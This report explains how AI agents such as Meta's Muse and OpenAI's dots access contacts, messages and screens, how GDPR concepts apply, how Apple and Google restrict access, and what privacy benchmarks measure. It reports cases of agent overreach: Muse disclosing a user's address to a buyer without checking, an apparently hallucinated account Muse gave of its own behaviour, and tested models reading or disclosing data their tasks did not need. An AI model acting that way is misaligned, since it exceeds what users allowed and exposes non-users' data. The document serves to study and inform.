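# AI agents and the personal data on a user's device: privacy exposure and data protection law

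## AI agents, personal data and the rules that apply

An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in apps or online services. People use agents to answer email, book travel and keep track of errands, and most of that work requires reading personal information such as contacts, calendars or messages. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs what organisations may do with information about people. After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version, the UK GDPR, which Parliament has since amended but which uses the same basic terms. Lawmakers wrote these rules before anyone sold agents to the general public, but the terms are broad enough to cover software that reads data on a phone.

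Agents of this kind became a mass-market product in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September for people aged 18 and over, and OpenAI launched a set of always-on agents inside ChatGPT, which it calls dots, on 29 September. Muse was available in Britain by 24 November. It reached the EU, where the GDPR applies, on 7 December, the date of Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026).

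### Three requests

Take an invented example. A user who rents a flat has given an agent access to the contacts, messages and files on a phone, and one evening makes three requests:

- Find a plumber's number in the contacts.
- Save the chat with the landlord to a file, for a dispute over the deposit.
- Correct a sister's address, which has the wrong house number.

For the plumber task, the agent only has to read data. For the landlord task, it exports data by copying it from an app into a file, which the user can then send to anyone. For the sister task, it changes a record, and the user may not notice a mistake until mail sent to the sister is returned.

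The plumber, the landlord and the sister are non-users, meaning people whose data is on the user's device or account but who have no part in the decision to use the agent. Everyone else in the address book is also a non-user, as is anyone mentioned in the landlord chat, such as a flatmate who paid late. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent that reads a person's texts also reads what friends and family sent, whether or not they agreed to it (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*).

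### The loop

A chatbot returns text in response to a prompt and leaves any further action to a person. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to show how an agent differs. A chatbot helps to draft a reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, read a colleague's message, work out an answer and send it. Both may use the same language model, but an agent has different software around the model that makes the agent, in Grantham-Philips' phrase, "run in a loop".

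In outline, the loop for the plumber task begins when the software passes the user's request to the language model, with a list of available actions such as searching the contacts or opening an app. The model's output names one of those actions, here a search of the contacts for "plumber". The software runs the search and feeds the result back to the model as new text. If the search finds nothing because the user saved the plumber under a first name, the model's next output might be a search of the messages for "boiler" or "leak", which the software also runs. This cycle of observing and acting repeats until the model produces an answer or a question for the user.

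An agent asked about a user's contacts can end up reading the user's messages, even though nobody planned it. The Spanish data protection authority's guidelines, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (AEPD, 2026), cover designs ranging from those where a programmer fixes the steps beforehand to those where the model chooses each step based on the last. When the model chooses the steps, neither the user nor the provider can list in advance exactly which data the agent will read. A precise search returns less data, but the model still has to process a message before its output can treat that message as irrelevant.

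Users see their request and the answer, but much of what happens in between is an exchange among pieces of software that they don't see. The AEPD treats each call to an outside service as a partial output of the system, which can carry personal data although the user may never notice it. Meta responds to this concern in its press release *Introducing Muse*, saying that Muse shows people a complete audit trail and checks with them before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Both examples send something to another party. For reading data, the person chooses which apps to connect and how much access to give, and the agent then reads within those limits.

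A loop can also begin without a request. A dot with no assigned task looks for ways to be useful, which OpenAI calls proactive research. According to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, a dot doing this can read data in the apps its owner has connected, but it can't change that data or message anyone. In the example, this rules out the sister task but still allows the plumber task. The restriction guards against unwanted changes but does not limit what the dot can read in those apps.

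### Where the reading takes place

Muse and the dots run mostly on remote computers rather than on the user's phone. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, suggests thinking of Muse as a computer on Meta's servers that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information. The phone app gives the user access to that computer. Riley reports that each dot has its own cloud computer, from which it can reach more than 4,000 apps, and that with permission it can also work directly on its owner's laptop.

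The most detailed account of the arrangement is *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), which comes from Meta's own engineering side. Each user gets a virtual machine, a walled-off share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. According to Sheasha, that machine stores the data and login credentials for every service the user connects. It also sends "limited data" onward when necessary for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical reports on how the system is performing). A message that Muse reads can therefore travel from the app or account to the virtual machine, and from there to wherever the model runs.

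The virtual machine runs on Meta's hardware. Sheasha calls it the user's own computer, which fairly describes who uses it, and Meta has worked to keep each user's machine separate from the others. Meta promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". This suggests that Meta had the technical means to access the machine at launch.

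If a plumber's number is stored only on the user's phone, a cloud agent can't read it until a copy has left the phone. Email is usually on a mail company's servers already, so an agent can reach it through a connector, a link the user authorises between the agent and an account or app. The connector moves the data from one company's computers to another's, and the phone may not be involved at all. Connectors are one of several ways an agent can get an app's data.

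The AEPD points out that an agent's components can all run locally, all run at an outside provider, or be split between the two, with the memory in one place and the model in another. An agent whose model ran on the phone could find the plumber without sending anyone's details off the device. The consumer products of 2026 often send the data they read because their makers built them that way. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly concluded in its *Tech Futures* report on agentic AI that a system's design affects how data protection law applies to it.

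### The terms of the GDPR

Lawyers can easily let the novelty of AI agents obscure familiar questions, a problem the AEPD calls "technological fog". To counter it, the AEPD gives the example of an agent that notices a trip in an employee's diary and books the travel. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do the same job with the same data. The questions about purpose, necessity and legal ground are the same in all three cases, so it helps to answer them for the assistant or travel agency first and then ask what the AI agent adds.

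The answers depend on a few definitions in Article 4. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It need not be private. A self-employed plumber's name and number are personal data even if they are painted on a van. A plumbing company's switchboard number, taken alone, generally is not, because a company is not a living person. One message can be about several people. If a landlord writes that a flatmate was late with the rent, the message contains information about both of them.

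Processing means anything done with personal data. The definition in Article 4 gives a long list of examples, which covers all three requests. Looking up the plumber is retrieval and consultation. Saving the landlord chat is storage, and sending it on is disclosure by transmission. Correcting the sister's address is "adaptation or alteration".

Consultation is the part of the GDPR's definition of processing that matters most for agents, because it means that an agent processes data by reading it, even if it does not keep, copy or pass on what it reads. An agent that opens the address book, finds no plumber and closes it again has processed the data of the people whose entries it read. The AEPD likewise considers that an agent with access to email accounts, notes and conversations processes the data of both the user and the other people whose data is stored there. Classifying an activity as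 processing means that it is a kind of activity the GDPR covers and that someone may have duties, not that it is wrong or harmful.

Those duties fall mainly on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. Two or more parties can be joint controllers. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf and instructions, as the travel agency in the AEPD's example would for the employer. With agents, it is harder than usual to tell who decides. According to the AEPD, the developers who design and tune an agent, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets the goal and chooses the tools all influence what it does. Any of them might appear to be the controller, and the ICO lists this uncertainty first among the new data protection risks from agents.

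The GDPR does not apply to what a person does in a purely personal or household activity. Looking up a plumber seems a clear case of that, but the exemption does not cover the company running the agent. Regulators have so far written mostly for organisations. The AEPD's 71-page guidelines do not cover domestic use, though they note that it may also have legal implications.

Under the GDPR, the people whom personal data is about are "data subjects", a term that covers both the user and the sister. The regulation has no separate categories for users and non-users, and she has no less protection when her address is stored on somebody else's phone. In practice, though, she has no easy way of knowing that an agent has read it.

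### The principles in Article 5

Article 5 sets out the principles that all processing under the GDPR must follow. The UK GDPR has the same set.

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must be open with them about what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: the controller collects data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not then use it in ways incompatible with them.
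- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take reasonable steps to fix or erase errors.
- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must guard the data against unauthorised use and against accidental loss or damage.
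- Accountability: the controller is responsible for following the other principles and must be able to show that it does.

Some of these principles are easy to match to the three requests. A wrong house number for the sister concerns accuracy, and keeping a copy of the landlord chat on a provider's computer after the dispute ends raises a question of storage limitation.

Purpose limitation and data minimisation are harder to apply, and they are linked. "Find the plumber's number" is a narrow purpose that requires a fairly specific piece of data, one entry in the contacts. "Help me with my life" is hardly a purpose at all, and almost any message could be relevant to it. A company selling a general-purpose agent has good commercial reasons to describe the purpose broadly. The ICO's list of risks includes both purposes set too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks and agents that process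 more personal information than their instructions require. Overly broad purposes make excessive processing difficult to detect, because there is no definite purpose to judge it against.

According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), EU users separately choose what Muse can read for a task that draws on a connected account, decide whether their conversations may help improve Meta's models, and approve an email or a purchase. This division is sensible and roughly tracks the law's distinction between having data and being free to use it for something else. However, a plumber, landlord or sister whose data Muse may read gets none of these choices. When Muse launched in Britain, Paul Arnold, the regulator's chief executive, wrote in the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand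 and control how the product uses their data. The statement leaves open how a member of the public without a Muse account or access to its settings would exercise that control. Meta has agreed to a voluntary scheme of monitoring and reporting with the regulator.

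## How an agent gets access to the data in apps

Operating systems limit apps' access to each other's data, strictly on phones and more loosely on computers. For example, the operating system (Android, iOS, macOS or Windows) normally blocks a shopping app from opening a messaging app's files. It treats an AI agent as another app, so the agent needs a way to reach other apps' data. There are roughly five ways, and they differ greatly in how much access they give beyond what the task needs.

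### Permission for one kind of data

The narrowest route is the familiar permission prompt. An app requests access to the contacts, calendar or photos, and once the user allows it, the operating system gives the app only that kind of data from then on. In the plumber task, an agent with only permission to read contacts could search the address book but not the messages.

Even so, the user usually gives the agent access to the whole address book. On Android, a single contacts prompt can cover both reading and changing entries, so someone who accepts it for the plumber task may also let the agent change the sister's address. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, iPhone owners have been able to share only selected contacts instead. This works well for inviting three friends to a game, but it helps less when an agent is asked to find the plumber's entry, because the user has to find the entry first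 in order to share it.

The permission controls only what the app receives on the device. The agent's app can send the contacts to its provider's servers, and the operating system doesn't track the copy. If the user later turns the permission off, the app can no longer read the contacts, but the copy remains on the servers and any changes the agent made remain in place. The same is true of the other four routes.

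### Connectors to an account

With a connector, the user signs in to a service such as email and approves the agent's request for access. The service then issues the agent a token, which lets it access the account without the password. This gives the agent access to the account on the service's servers, which may hold many years of mail no longer stored on the user's phone.

How much data the key gives access to depends partly on the service and partly on the agent's maker. According to Fast Company Middle East, users of Meta's Muse agent choose whether it can only read their email or can also send it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) adds that users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate component called Sentinel allows an action that Muse proposes, blocks it, or sends it to the user for approval. These controls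 are useful, but Meta's software enforces them. If an email service issues a key to the whole mailbox and the user limits Muse to one task, the service would still give Muse access to the whole mailbox.

Users also misjudge what they have approved. Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, used Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He gave it "always allow" permission when he first connected his profile, which held his pickup address. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer the address without checking with Robb, who told Grantham-Philips he had expected it to check first. More frequent checks could prevent this, but Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex.

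Disconnecting the account cancels the key but doesn't delete the data already on the provider's computer. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Grantham-Philips that there is "no taking back" what an agent has already seen. Users can tell Muse to forget specific things or delete their message history, but these are separate steps from disconnecting. Similarly, users can stop an OpenAI dot and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but this doesn't automatically delete what the dot received earlier.

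### Screenshots

Many apps offer no connector, but an agent can still use them as a person would, by looking at the screen. The agent's software takes a screenshot, the model works out where the button or text is, and the software clicks or types there and then takes another screenshot.

An agent that reads the screen of the user's own device needs permission to record it. The agent can then see everything displayed, including a message from someone else that arrives during the recording. Since Android 14, users have had to approve each new recording session, so the permission at least ends with the session. If the model runs in the cloud, the captured images leave the device.

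A cloud agent such as Muse can also do all this without accessing the user's device, because its virtual machine has its own browser. If the user signs in to a website there, the page loads on Meta's hardware, so no phone permission applies to it. To end that access, the user has to sign out of the site in that browser or remove the stored login.

### Accessibility services

Operating systems include an accessibility interface for people who can't see a screen or use a touchscreen. In any app, it lets a screen reader get the text of every button and paragraph to speak aloud, and lets a voice-control tool press the buttons. An agent can use the same interface, which is often better than screenshots because the model doesn't have to read the text from an image.

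One permission therefore gives the agent access to nearly everything that appears in nearly every app, including messages that are encrypted in transit. The messaging app has to decrypt the landlord chat to show it to the user, and the accessibility interface gives the agent the decrypted text.

The Mac's version had grown broader still by autumn 2026. In macOS 27.2, a single switch called "Device Control and Data Access" lets an app view and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026). *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026) points out that an app can get some protected data indirectly by operating the app that owns it. For example, an agent that can't open the file containing the user's messages could read them in the Messages app.

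### Full Disk Access

The broadest route to stored data is a Mac setting called Full Disk Access. macOS normally blocks apps from certain folders, such as those for mail and messages, even if they can read most other files. Full Disk Access lifts this block, which a backup program needs to copy everything. According to Apple's support page *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, such an app can "read, change, delete, and export this data without asking". The data includes messages, emails, photos and the files of other user accounts on the same Mac. A person who grants this access therefore also exposes the data of a partner or child who has a separate account on the family computer.

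An agent with Full Disk Access can easily read a user's Messages history. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* explains that the whole history sits in one database file in the user's Library folder. The company, which sells Mac security software, adds that if the user has given Full Disk Access to a terminal (the window in which programmers type commands), programs that run inside it can read the database too. Some agents run in a terminal. Their users may have granted the terminal access years earlier for an unrelated job, and may never see a prompt that names the agent.

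### The dispute over Muse and a journalist's messages

In late September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read private messages on his Mac that he never asked it to read. According to Grantham-Philips's summary of the report, Muse monitored the Mac's notifications, including those from Messages, although he had not given it that access. In a second article Aten wrote that he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but found Messages switched on when he later checked Muse's settings.

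Meta denied that this could happen without the user's consent. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the integration "entirely opt-in" and said the user must separately approve Full Disk Access in macOS and a Messages connector inside Muse. Aten said he had approved neither.

Two Mac developers looked into it. Manton Reece added test code to his own app to try to open the Messages database. Like Muse, his app runs outside Apple's sandbox, which limits what an app can access. macOS blocked the attempt. Reece then tried through Terminal, in case Muse had used another app's access, and this produced a further prompt. *Muse privacy and trust* (Reece, 2026) argues that Aten would have noticed that prompt. Reece also concludes that the story about notifications was a hallucination, a false explanation Muse had generated of its own behaviour.

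Jeff Johnson found the description in Aten's articles confusing and tried to reproduce the events. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have given it Full Disk Access at some point: "There's no other plausible explanation" (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*).

The tests are good evidence about the first approval, because macOS enforces it and Meta can't override it. They provide no evidence about the second, because the connector is a switch in Meta's own software. An outsider can't tell from the behaviour of macOS whether Aten turned the connector on, deliberately or by accident, or whether a fault did. Aten's statement that he declined and Stone's statement that the feature is opt-in could both be honest.

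The order of events is also unclear. Heer reads the second article as implying that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read messages afterwards. Heer thinks that would point to a possible security flaw in macOS. A more ordinary explanation, which would require no flaw, is that Muse copied the messages while the permission was on and later answered from the copy. A dated record of which files Muse opened would resolve most of this uncertainty. Without one, as Reece says, it is hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. On either account, the people who had written to Aten had no say in the approvals.

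### Apple's response

On 2 October Apple told developers in a notice that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that AI agents would make the risk much greater. Apple promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". It named no company, though Heer takes the notice to be a response to Aten's claim. Unusually for a notice about permissions, it also warned that, in the case of communication apps, such access can compromise the privacy of the people on the other end.

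The details came on 16 November with the second test version of macOS 27.3:

- **Folders instead of the whole disk.** When a user adds an app to Full Disk Access, the default is now to choose particular folders.
- **Apps instead of the whole Mac.** Apple split the "Device Control and Data Access" switch in two. One half, Accessibility, is meant for assistive technology. The other, System & App Protection Override, is for automation, and the user can let a tool control Mail, say, but not Messages.
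- **Asking each time.** For each app on that list, the user picks "Ask First" or "At Any Time".
- **A visible sign.** A blue indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another through the override.

A user can still grant full access, but it takes more effort. Heer (2026), in *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, compares the process to initialling each paragraph of a contract. The user must first click three red "OK" buttons, which cover full access to the data, hidden and recently deleted photos, and the ability to browse websites as the user, including bank and medical accounts. The user can then turn the setting on, and must enter a password afterward.

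The new rules apply only to new requests, so anybody who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September keeps the old arrangement after updating. To limit the agent to a few folders, they have to remove the app from the list and add it again, and people who don't remember granting access are unlikely to do that. Makers of backup and assistive software can apply to keep the old, simpler process for new installations. Apple says known apps of these kinds keep it for now without applying (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*).

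Developers found that in the second test version, an app could not specify which folders it needed or check which ones it had been given, so it had to send the user to the settings with written instructions. Tsai, in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026), also calls for a read-only option. The folder permission that lets an agent read a file also lets it change or delete one, although the plumber and landlord tasks require no changes to existing data.

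Others disliked the friction itself. Early testers complained on Reddit that they couldn't dismiss the blue indicator, and one found it especially annoying for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. The developer Peter Steinberger objected that people had asked for fewer alerts so that agents could work unattended, but Apple had added new ones. His objection is reasonable for a Mac like his, which held no personal data. But on a computer full of other people's messages, an agent working unattended is what the alerts are meant to warn about.

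None of this had reached the general public by early December. On 4 December macOS 27.3 was still in testing, and its latest beta added a feature called Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). That appears to fix part of what Tsai complained about. The prompts also show how many emails the user would expose (AppleInsider, 2026, *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk*). This number is more informative than a general warning, although it doesn't show how many other people wrote the emails.

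### Does this favour Siri?

Apple makes the rules for agents on the Mac and also makes an assistant, Siri, that competes with them. Heer raised this problem in October, before the details were known. In macOS 27, an outside agent has no access until the user grants it, while Siri and Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, have access to an app unless the user excludes it. Each extra warning about outside agents makes Siri more attractive. Heer worries more generally that the companies the European Commission calls "gatekeepers" will use privacy arguments to hold back competitors.

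Heer doesn't believe that Apple's motive is to protect Siri, and the changes turned out milder than he had feared. In November he called the choice of folders an improvement overall, but complained that the red buttons make any app that requests full access look like malware. The difference in starting points still remains, and its effect is much the same whatever Apple's motive. A similar complaint applies to Apple's concern for the people users write to. Heer notes that, by default, iCloud backups include a device's message history in a form that Apple can decrypt, and that a user who turns on stronger encryption can't make the other person in the conversation do the same.

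### Android: accessibility and app functions

Google controls the use of Android's accessibility interface partly through its app store rules. A Play Store policy revision that Google announced in October 2025 bars apps from using the interface to plan and carry out actions autonomously, which is roughly what an AI agent does. The rule covers only apps distributed through the store. Apps from elsewhere can still request access to the interface, though since Android 13 users have had to take extra steps to allow it.

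Google's alternative is app functions, which arrived with Android 16 in 2025. An app's developer lists specific actions that other software may call, such as creating a note. An agent sends a request with the details and gets a result back, without seeing the screen. For the plumber task, a contacts app could offer a search function that returned only the matching entry, so the agent would not see the rest of the address book. This depends on how the developer writes the function, since one that returned every contact would expose as many contacts as the old permission.

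An agent needs a special permission to call other apps' functions, and at launch Google reserved it for privileged software, which comes installed on the phone. Google's own assistant, Gemini, has this status on many phones, but an independent company's agent generally doesn't unless the company makes a deal with a manufacturer.

### The Doubao phone

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, made such a deal. On 1 December 2025 it released a preview of an assistant based on its chatbot Doubao, on a phone built by ZTE. The assistant could operate other apps on the owner's behalf, for example to compare prices across several shopping apps and place an order.

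ByteDance's assistant used an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS instead of the accessibility interface. The permission lets software send taps and keystrokes to any app as if the user had made them. Android restricts it to software digitally signed by the phone maker, so an ordinary app can't get it by asking the user. ByteDance said that phone owners had to authorise the permission's use, and that competing assistants needed similar permissions.

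Within days, the phone's users reported that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, was logging them out or flagging their logins as abnormal. Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had done nothing special and that the phone had probably triggered existing security measures. Shopping and payment apps also obstructed the assistant. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and soon afterwards restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

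In this case, the owner and the manufacturer had agreed, but the app makers, whom the permission prompts leave out, could still refuse. They had commercial as well as security reasons, since people see fewer advertisements when an assistant shops for them. Their refusal also happened to protect the people the owner talked to on WeChat, whom nobody had consulted. ByteDance said that it did not store screen contents on its servers or use them for training, but the assistant could still send the screen to the cloud under that commitment.

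## What an agent sees when it reads contacts, messages and screens

An agent that sends the screen to the cloud, as the Doubao assistant could, usually sends all of it, even if the task needs only one line. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking an agent to send a beach photo to Bob. While the agent looks for Bob and the photo, its screenshots can also show which apps the user has, other recent contacts, previews of their messages, and the photos stored next to the right one. This is incidental exposure, meaning that the agent sees personal data the task does not need, and it requires no attacker or malfunction.

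### From the request to the provider

Suppose the agent does the plumber task by operating the phone's screen, using a model that runs in the cloud.

1. The user asks for the plumber's number. The software takes a screenshot of the home screen and sends it to the model with the request. The image shows the user's apps, a widget with tomorrow's appointments and a notification of a message from the sister.
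2. The model's output is a tap on the contacts app. The next screenshot shows the top of the address book, perhaps a dozen names.
3. The software types "plum" into the search box, to catch both "plumber" and "plumbing". Six contacts appear: the plumber and five people called Plummer.
4. The software opens the plumber's entry, which contains the number, a home address and a note about what the last job cost.

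By the time the user gets one phone number, the provider has received four images. If the search had failed and the agent had opened the messaging app, the first screen would typically have shown the latest line of each recent conversation.

The user can't tell from the answer that the agent also read about the Plummers. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) call this "silent access" and describe how medical agents can retrieve patients' identifiers without revealing them. Checking only what the agent writes can't detect it. The images may also be kept after the task ends. In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) note that cloud model services may keep such data in abuse-monitoring logs, for example for up to 30 days by default.

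Agents that use connectors receive text instead of images, but the problem is much the same. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a test environment with working email, chat and calendar services. There, a single read can return both a fact the agent needs and one it should protect, for instance when both are in the same email. Both facts then stay in the model's context, the text it works from, for the rest of the task.

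### Needed, seen in passing, inferred

The agent needs the plumber's number for the task. In passing, it also sees the Plummers' details, the appointments and the sister's message. A third kind of data is facts that appear on none of the screens but that a model can infer by combining what it sees there.

Whether an item is necessary or incidental depends on the task. A message from the user's sister is incidental when the user wants a plumber, but necessary when the user asks what she wants. So a fixed list of sensitive items can't determine what an agent should see.

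Inference is the easiest kind of exposure to miss. Suppose the landlord chat mentions that the flatmate paid late, the calendar lists the flatmate's leaving drinks, and the flatmate has asked to borrow a suit for an interview. None of this shows that the flatmate is out of work, but a model that has read all three items could easily conclude it. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves an itemised list of purchases it didn't need, from which it can infer a pregnancy. Such conclusions can be wrong, since the flatmate may only be changing jobs, but they can still do as much damage as correct ones.

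### A measure of the excess

Let A be the set of items the agent read and N the set the task needed. The excess share is

|A \ N| / |A|

where A \ N means the items in A that are not in N, and the vertical bars mean "the number of". Counting only the search results in the plumber task, the agent read 6 contacts and needed 1, so the excess share is 5/6, or 83%. If the agent had instead read the whole address book of 412 contacts, it would be 411/412, or 99.8%.

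The full read has only a slightly higher excess share than the search, but it exposes 411 people unnecessarily instead of 5. When an agent reads the whole address book, the share also barely changes with the number of contacts, and it would still be almost 100% for 4,000. The number of people exposed unnecessarily can mislead too. An agent that reads 65 contacts to send 60 wedding invitations also exposes 5 people unnecessarily, but its excess share is under 8%, and few people would call it careless.

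Neither number reflects how sensitive the data is. Shen and colleagues handle this by giving each unneeded fact a weight: 1 for someone's identity or preferences, 2 for the content of private messages, and 3 for matters such as health, money or legal trouble. Suppose the agent searches the messages for "boiler" and gets four results. One contains the plumber's number, two are friends complaining about heating bills, and in the last the flatmate writes that the cold is making their asthma worse. With these weights, the three ways of finding the plumber compare as follows:

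| What the agent reads | Items read | Not needed | Excess share | Weighted excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact search | 6 | 5 | 83% | 5 |
| Whole address book | 412 | 411 | 99.8% | 411 |
| Message search | 4 | 3 | 75% | 7 |

The message search has the lowest count and the lowest share, but it has a higher weighted excess than the contact search because the messages contain more sensitive data. The weights are a judgement. Nobody has shown that asthma is three times as sensitive as a surname, though most people would agree that it is more sensitive.

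The measure also depends on what counts as needed. Zhang and colleagues include an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. This rule is sensible but easier to apply after the task is done. Since an agent has to read an entry to rule it out, some excess is often unavoidable, and it is fair to compare the agent's search with the narrowest one available. The result also depends on the unit chosen. If each field of a contact counts as an item, opening only the plumber's entry still produces an excess, because the agent also reads the home address and the note. Because A contains only what the agent read, the measure leaves out whatever a model infers.

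### How much agents read in tests

Shen and colleagues planted private facts in shopping, health, messaging, photo, file and email apps, then had an agent carry out 28 tasks. They measured how many of the facts not needed for the tasks a second model could recover from the screenshots. With no protection, the agent fully completed 24 tasks, and the second model could recover 77% of the planted facts, by weight, from the screenshots of those runs. The figure was 100% in mock apps built for the test but 43% in Gmail, Drive and Photos. The results are therefore better evidence of how exposure happens than of how much a typical user would experience.

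An agent that works from screenshots has little control over what else is on the screen. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that could choose what to read. Each of their 1,182 cases used invented records and included a way to complete the task without reading anything unneeded. For example, an agent asked for today's vital signs could request only those or load the patient's whole history, and one that needed two laboratory results could request only those two fields or all the fields.

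All ten models sometimes read data they didn't need. GPT-5.1 did so in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48%. A small Llama model had the lowest rate, 7%, but completed only 54% of the tasks. Models that completed more tasks also tended to read more unneeded data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. Excess reading can still fall from one release to the next. The rate fell from 28% for GPT-4.1 to 21% for GPT-5.1, which completed slightly more tasks, and from 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

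These percentages show how often agents read too much, not how much extra data they read, so a case counts once whether the agent opened one extra file or read a whole database. Zhang and colleagues also built each case around a particular opportunity to read too much, so the rates in everyday use are probably different.

### Can agents recognise private content?

An agent that recognised private content could at least warn the user before going further. In *Mind the Third Eye!* (August 2025), Lin, Li and colleagues tested whether agents do this, using SAPA-Bench, a set of 7,138 scenarios from 50 popular English-language phone apps. Each scenario pairs a screenshot with an instruction, such as entering a password to log in. The ideal response warns the user of the risk and asks for confirmation.

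Lin and colleagues tested seven models: two built to operate phones, three general open models, and the commercial models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They scored each model on five things:

- **Recognition:** how often it flagged a scenario as private.
- **Location:** whether it correctly placed the private content in the screenshot or in the instruction.
- **Severity:** whether it chose the right level out of low, medium and high.
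- **Category:** whether it chose the right type out of eight, such as account credentials or communication content.
- **Risk awareness:** how often it gave a suitable warning, which another language model judged against a reference answer.

GPT-4o flagged 80% of the scenarios and Gemini 76%, but the two phone agents flagged only about a third. No model got the severity right more than 32% of the time or the category more than 35%. Without a hint about privacy, the models gave suitable warnings in 12% to 22% of scenarios. An explicit hint raised this to 67% for Gemini and 55% for GPT-4o, but Show-UI, one of the phone agents, reached only 19%.

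Every scenario in the benchmark is privacy-sensitive, which is a serious gap. A model that flagged everything would score 100% for recognition, with no penalty for false alarms. The open model LLaVA-NeXT may have come close to doing this. It flagged about 80% of scenarios at every level of severity but chose the right category less than 3% of the time.

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to select the screenshots and draft the labels, then tested it on the result. Two human reviewers checked the labels for each scenario, but the final round took about 50 hours in total, or roughly 13 seconds per check.

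These scores are out of date, since the makers of both commercial models have replaced them several times. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight later models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 4,080 screenshots from agents at work. On Android, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89% of the time on average. But they found only 53% of the individual private items, and they also got the risk level, the category and whether the task needed the item all correct for just 9%. On desktop computers, where screens are more crowded, the three figures were 63%, 14% and 0.6%.

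The two tests differ too much for the rise from 80% to 89% to measure progress. The later test also gives no credit to a model that reads a name correctly but draws the box around it loosely. People find the labelling hard too. Agreement among the ten annotators was 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Better recognition wouldn't necessarily make agents more discreet. GPT-5.4 disclosed at least one fact it should have protected in 33% of Wang and Zhang's 389 tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 59%. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced the average across five models only from 47% to 43%. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in office work. The nine agents it tested scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for completing tasks but often passed private details to tools that didn't need them, especially in support tickets.

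With a cloud agent, the provider has already received a screenshot by the time the model recognises that it is private. Preventing this requires a check on the phone itself. Tools that mask parts of the screen before upload reduce exposure, but the agent then completes fewer tasks.

### What a model can infer from screenshots

PriMobiBench, which Cen and colleagues published in September 2026, measures how much a model can infer about a phone's owner from screenshots taken during an agent's ordinary work. The concern is that the model's provider, or anyone else with access to the images, could use them to build a profile of the owner.

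Cen and colleagues invented 50 people, each with 25 attributes covering identity, social life, habits, health and money, from phone number to income level and sexual orientation. An agent carried out routine tasks in 16 Android apps, and the researchers placed details from the profiles into its screenshots. They mostly entered the details in the apps, and used an image generator for the remaining 32%. The 320 runs averaged about 11 screenshots each and contained 2,960 private details in total.

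Five models then had to pick out the private details on each screenshot and build a profile of the owner from the whole run. GPT-5-mini, one of the five, also judged whether the answers matched the truth. Human checkers agreed with its judgements in 98.5% of a sample of 400.

GPT-5-mini also did best at both tasks. Cen and colleagues report its success rate at picking out details as 82.5% in the abstract but 74.7% in the discussion of results. The higher figure is probably right, because the discussion seems to misstate another model's rate too. The discussion puts GLM-4.5V's overall rate at 63.4%, below the model's rates for both explicit details (79.7%) and inferred ones (63.9%). An overall rate should lie between those two, as the 70.7% in a later table does.

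When building profiles, GPT-5-mini got about 70% of attributes right if told to reason step by step, and 42% if simply asked to describe the owner. It did better on explicit identifiers (83%) than on attributes it had to infer (59%). The weakest model, Qwen2.5VL-7B, scored 59% and 26%. Names, phone numbers and email addresses were easy to identify, while shopping preferences and lifestyle were hard. Some of the evidence came from things people rarely think of as private, such as the icons of installed apps.

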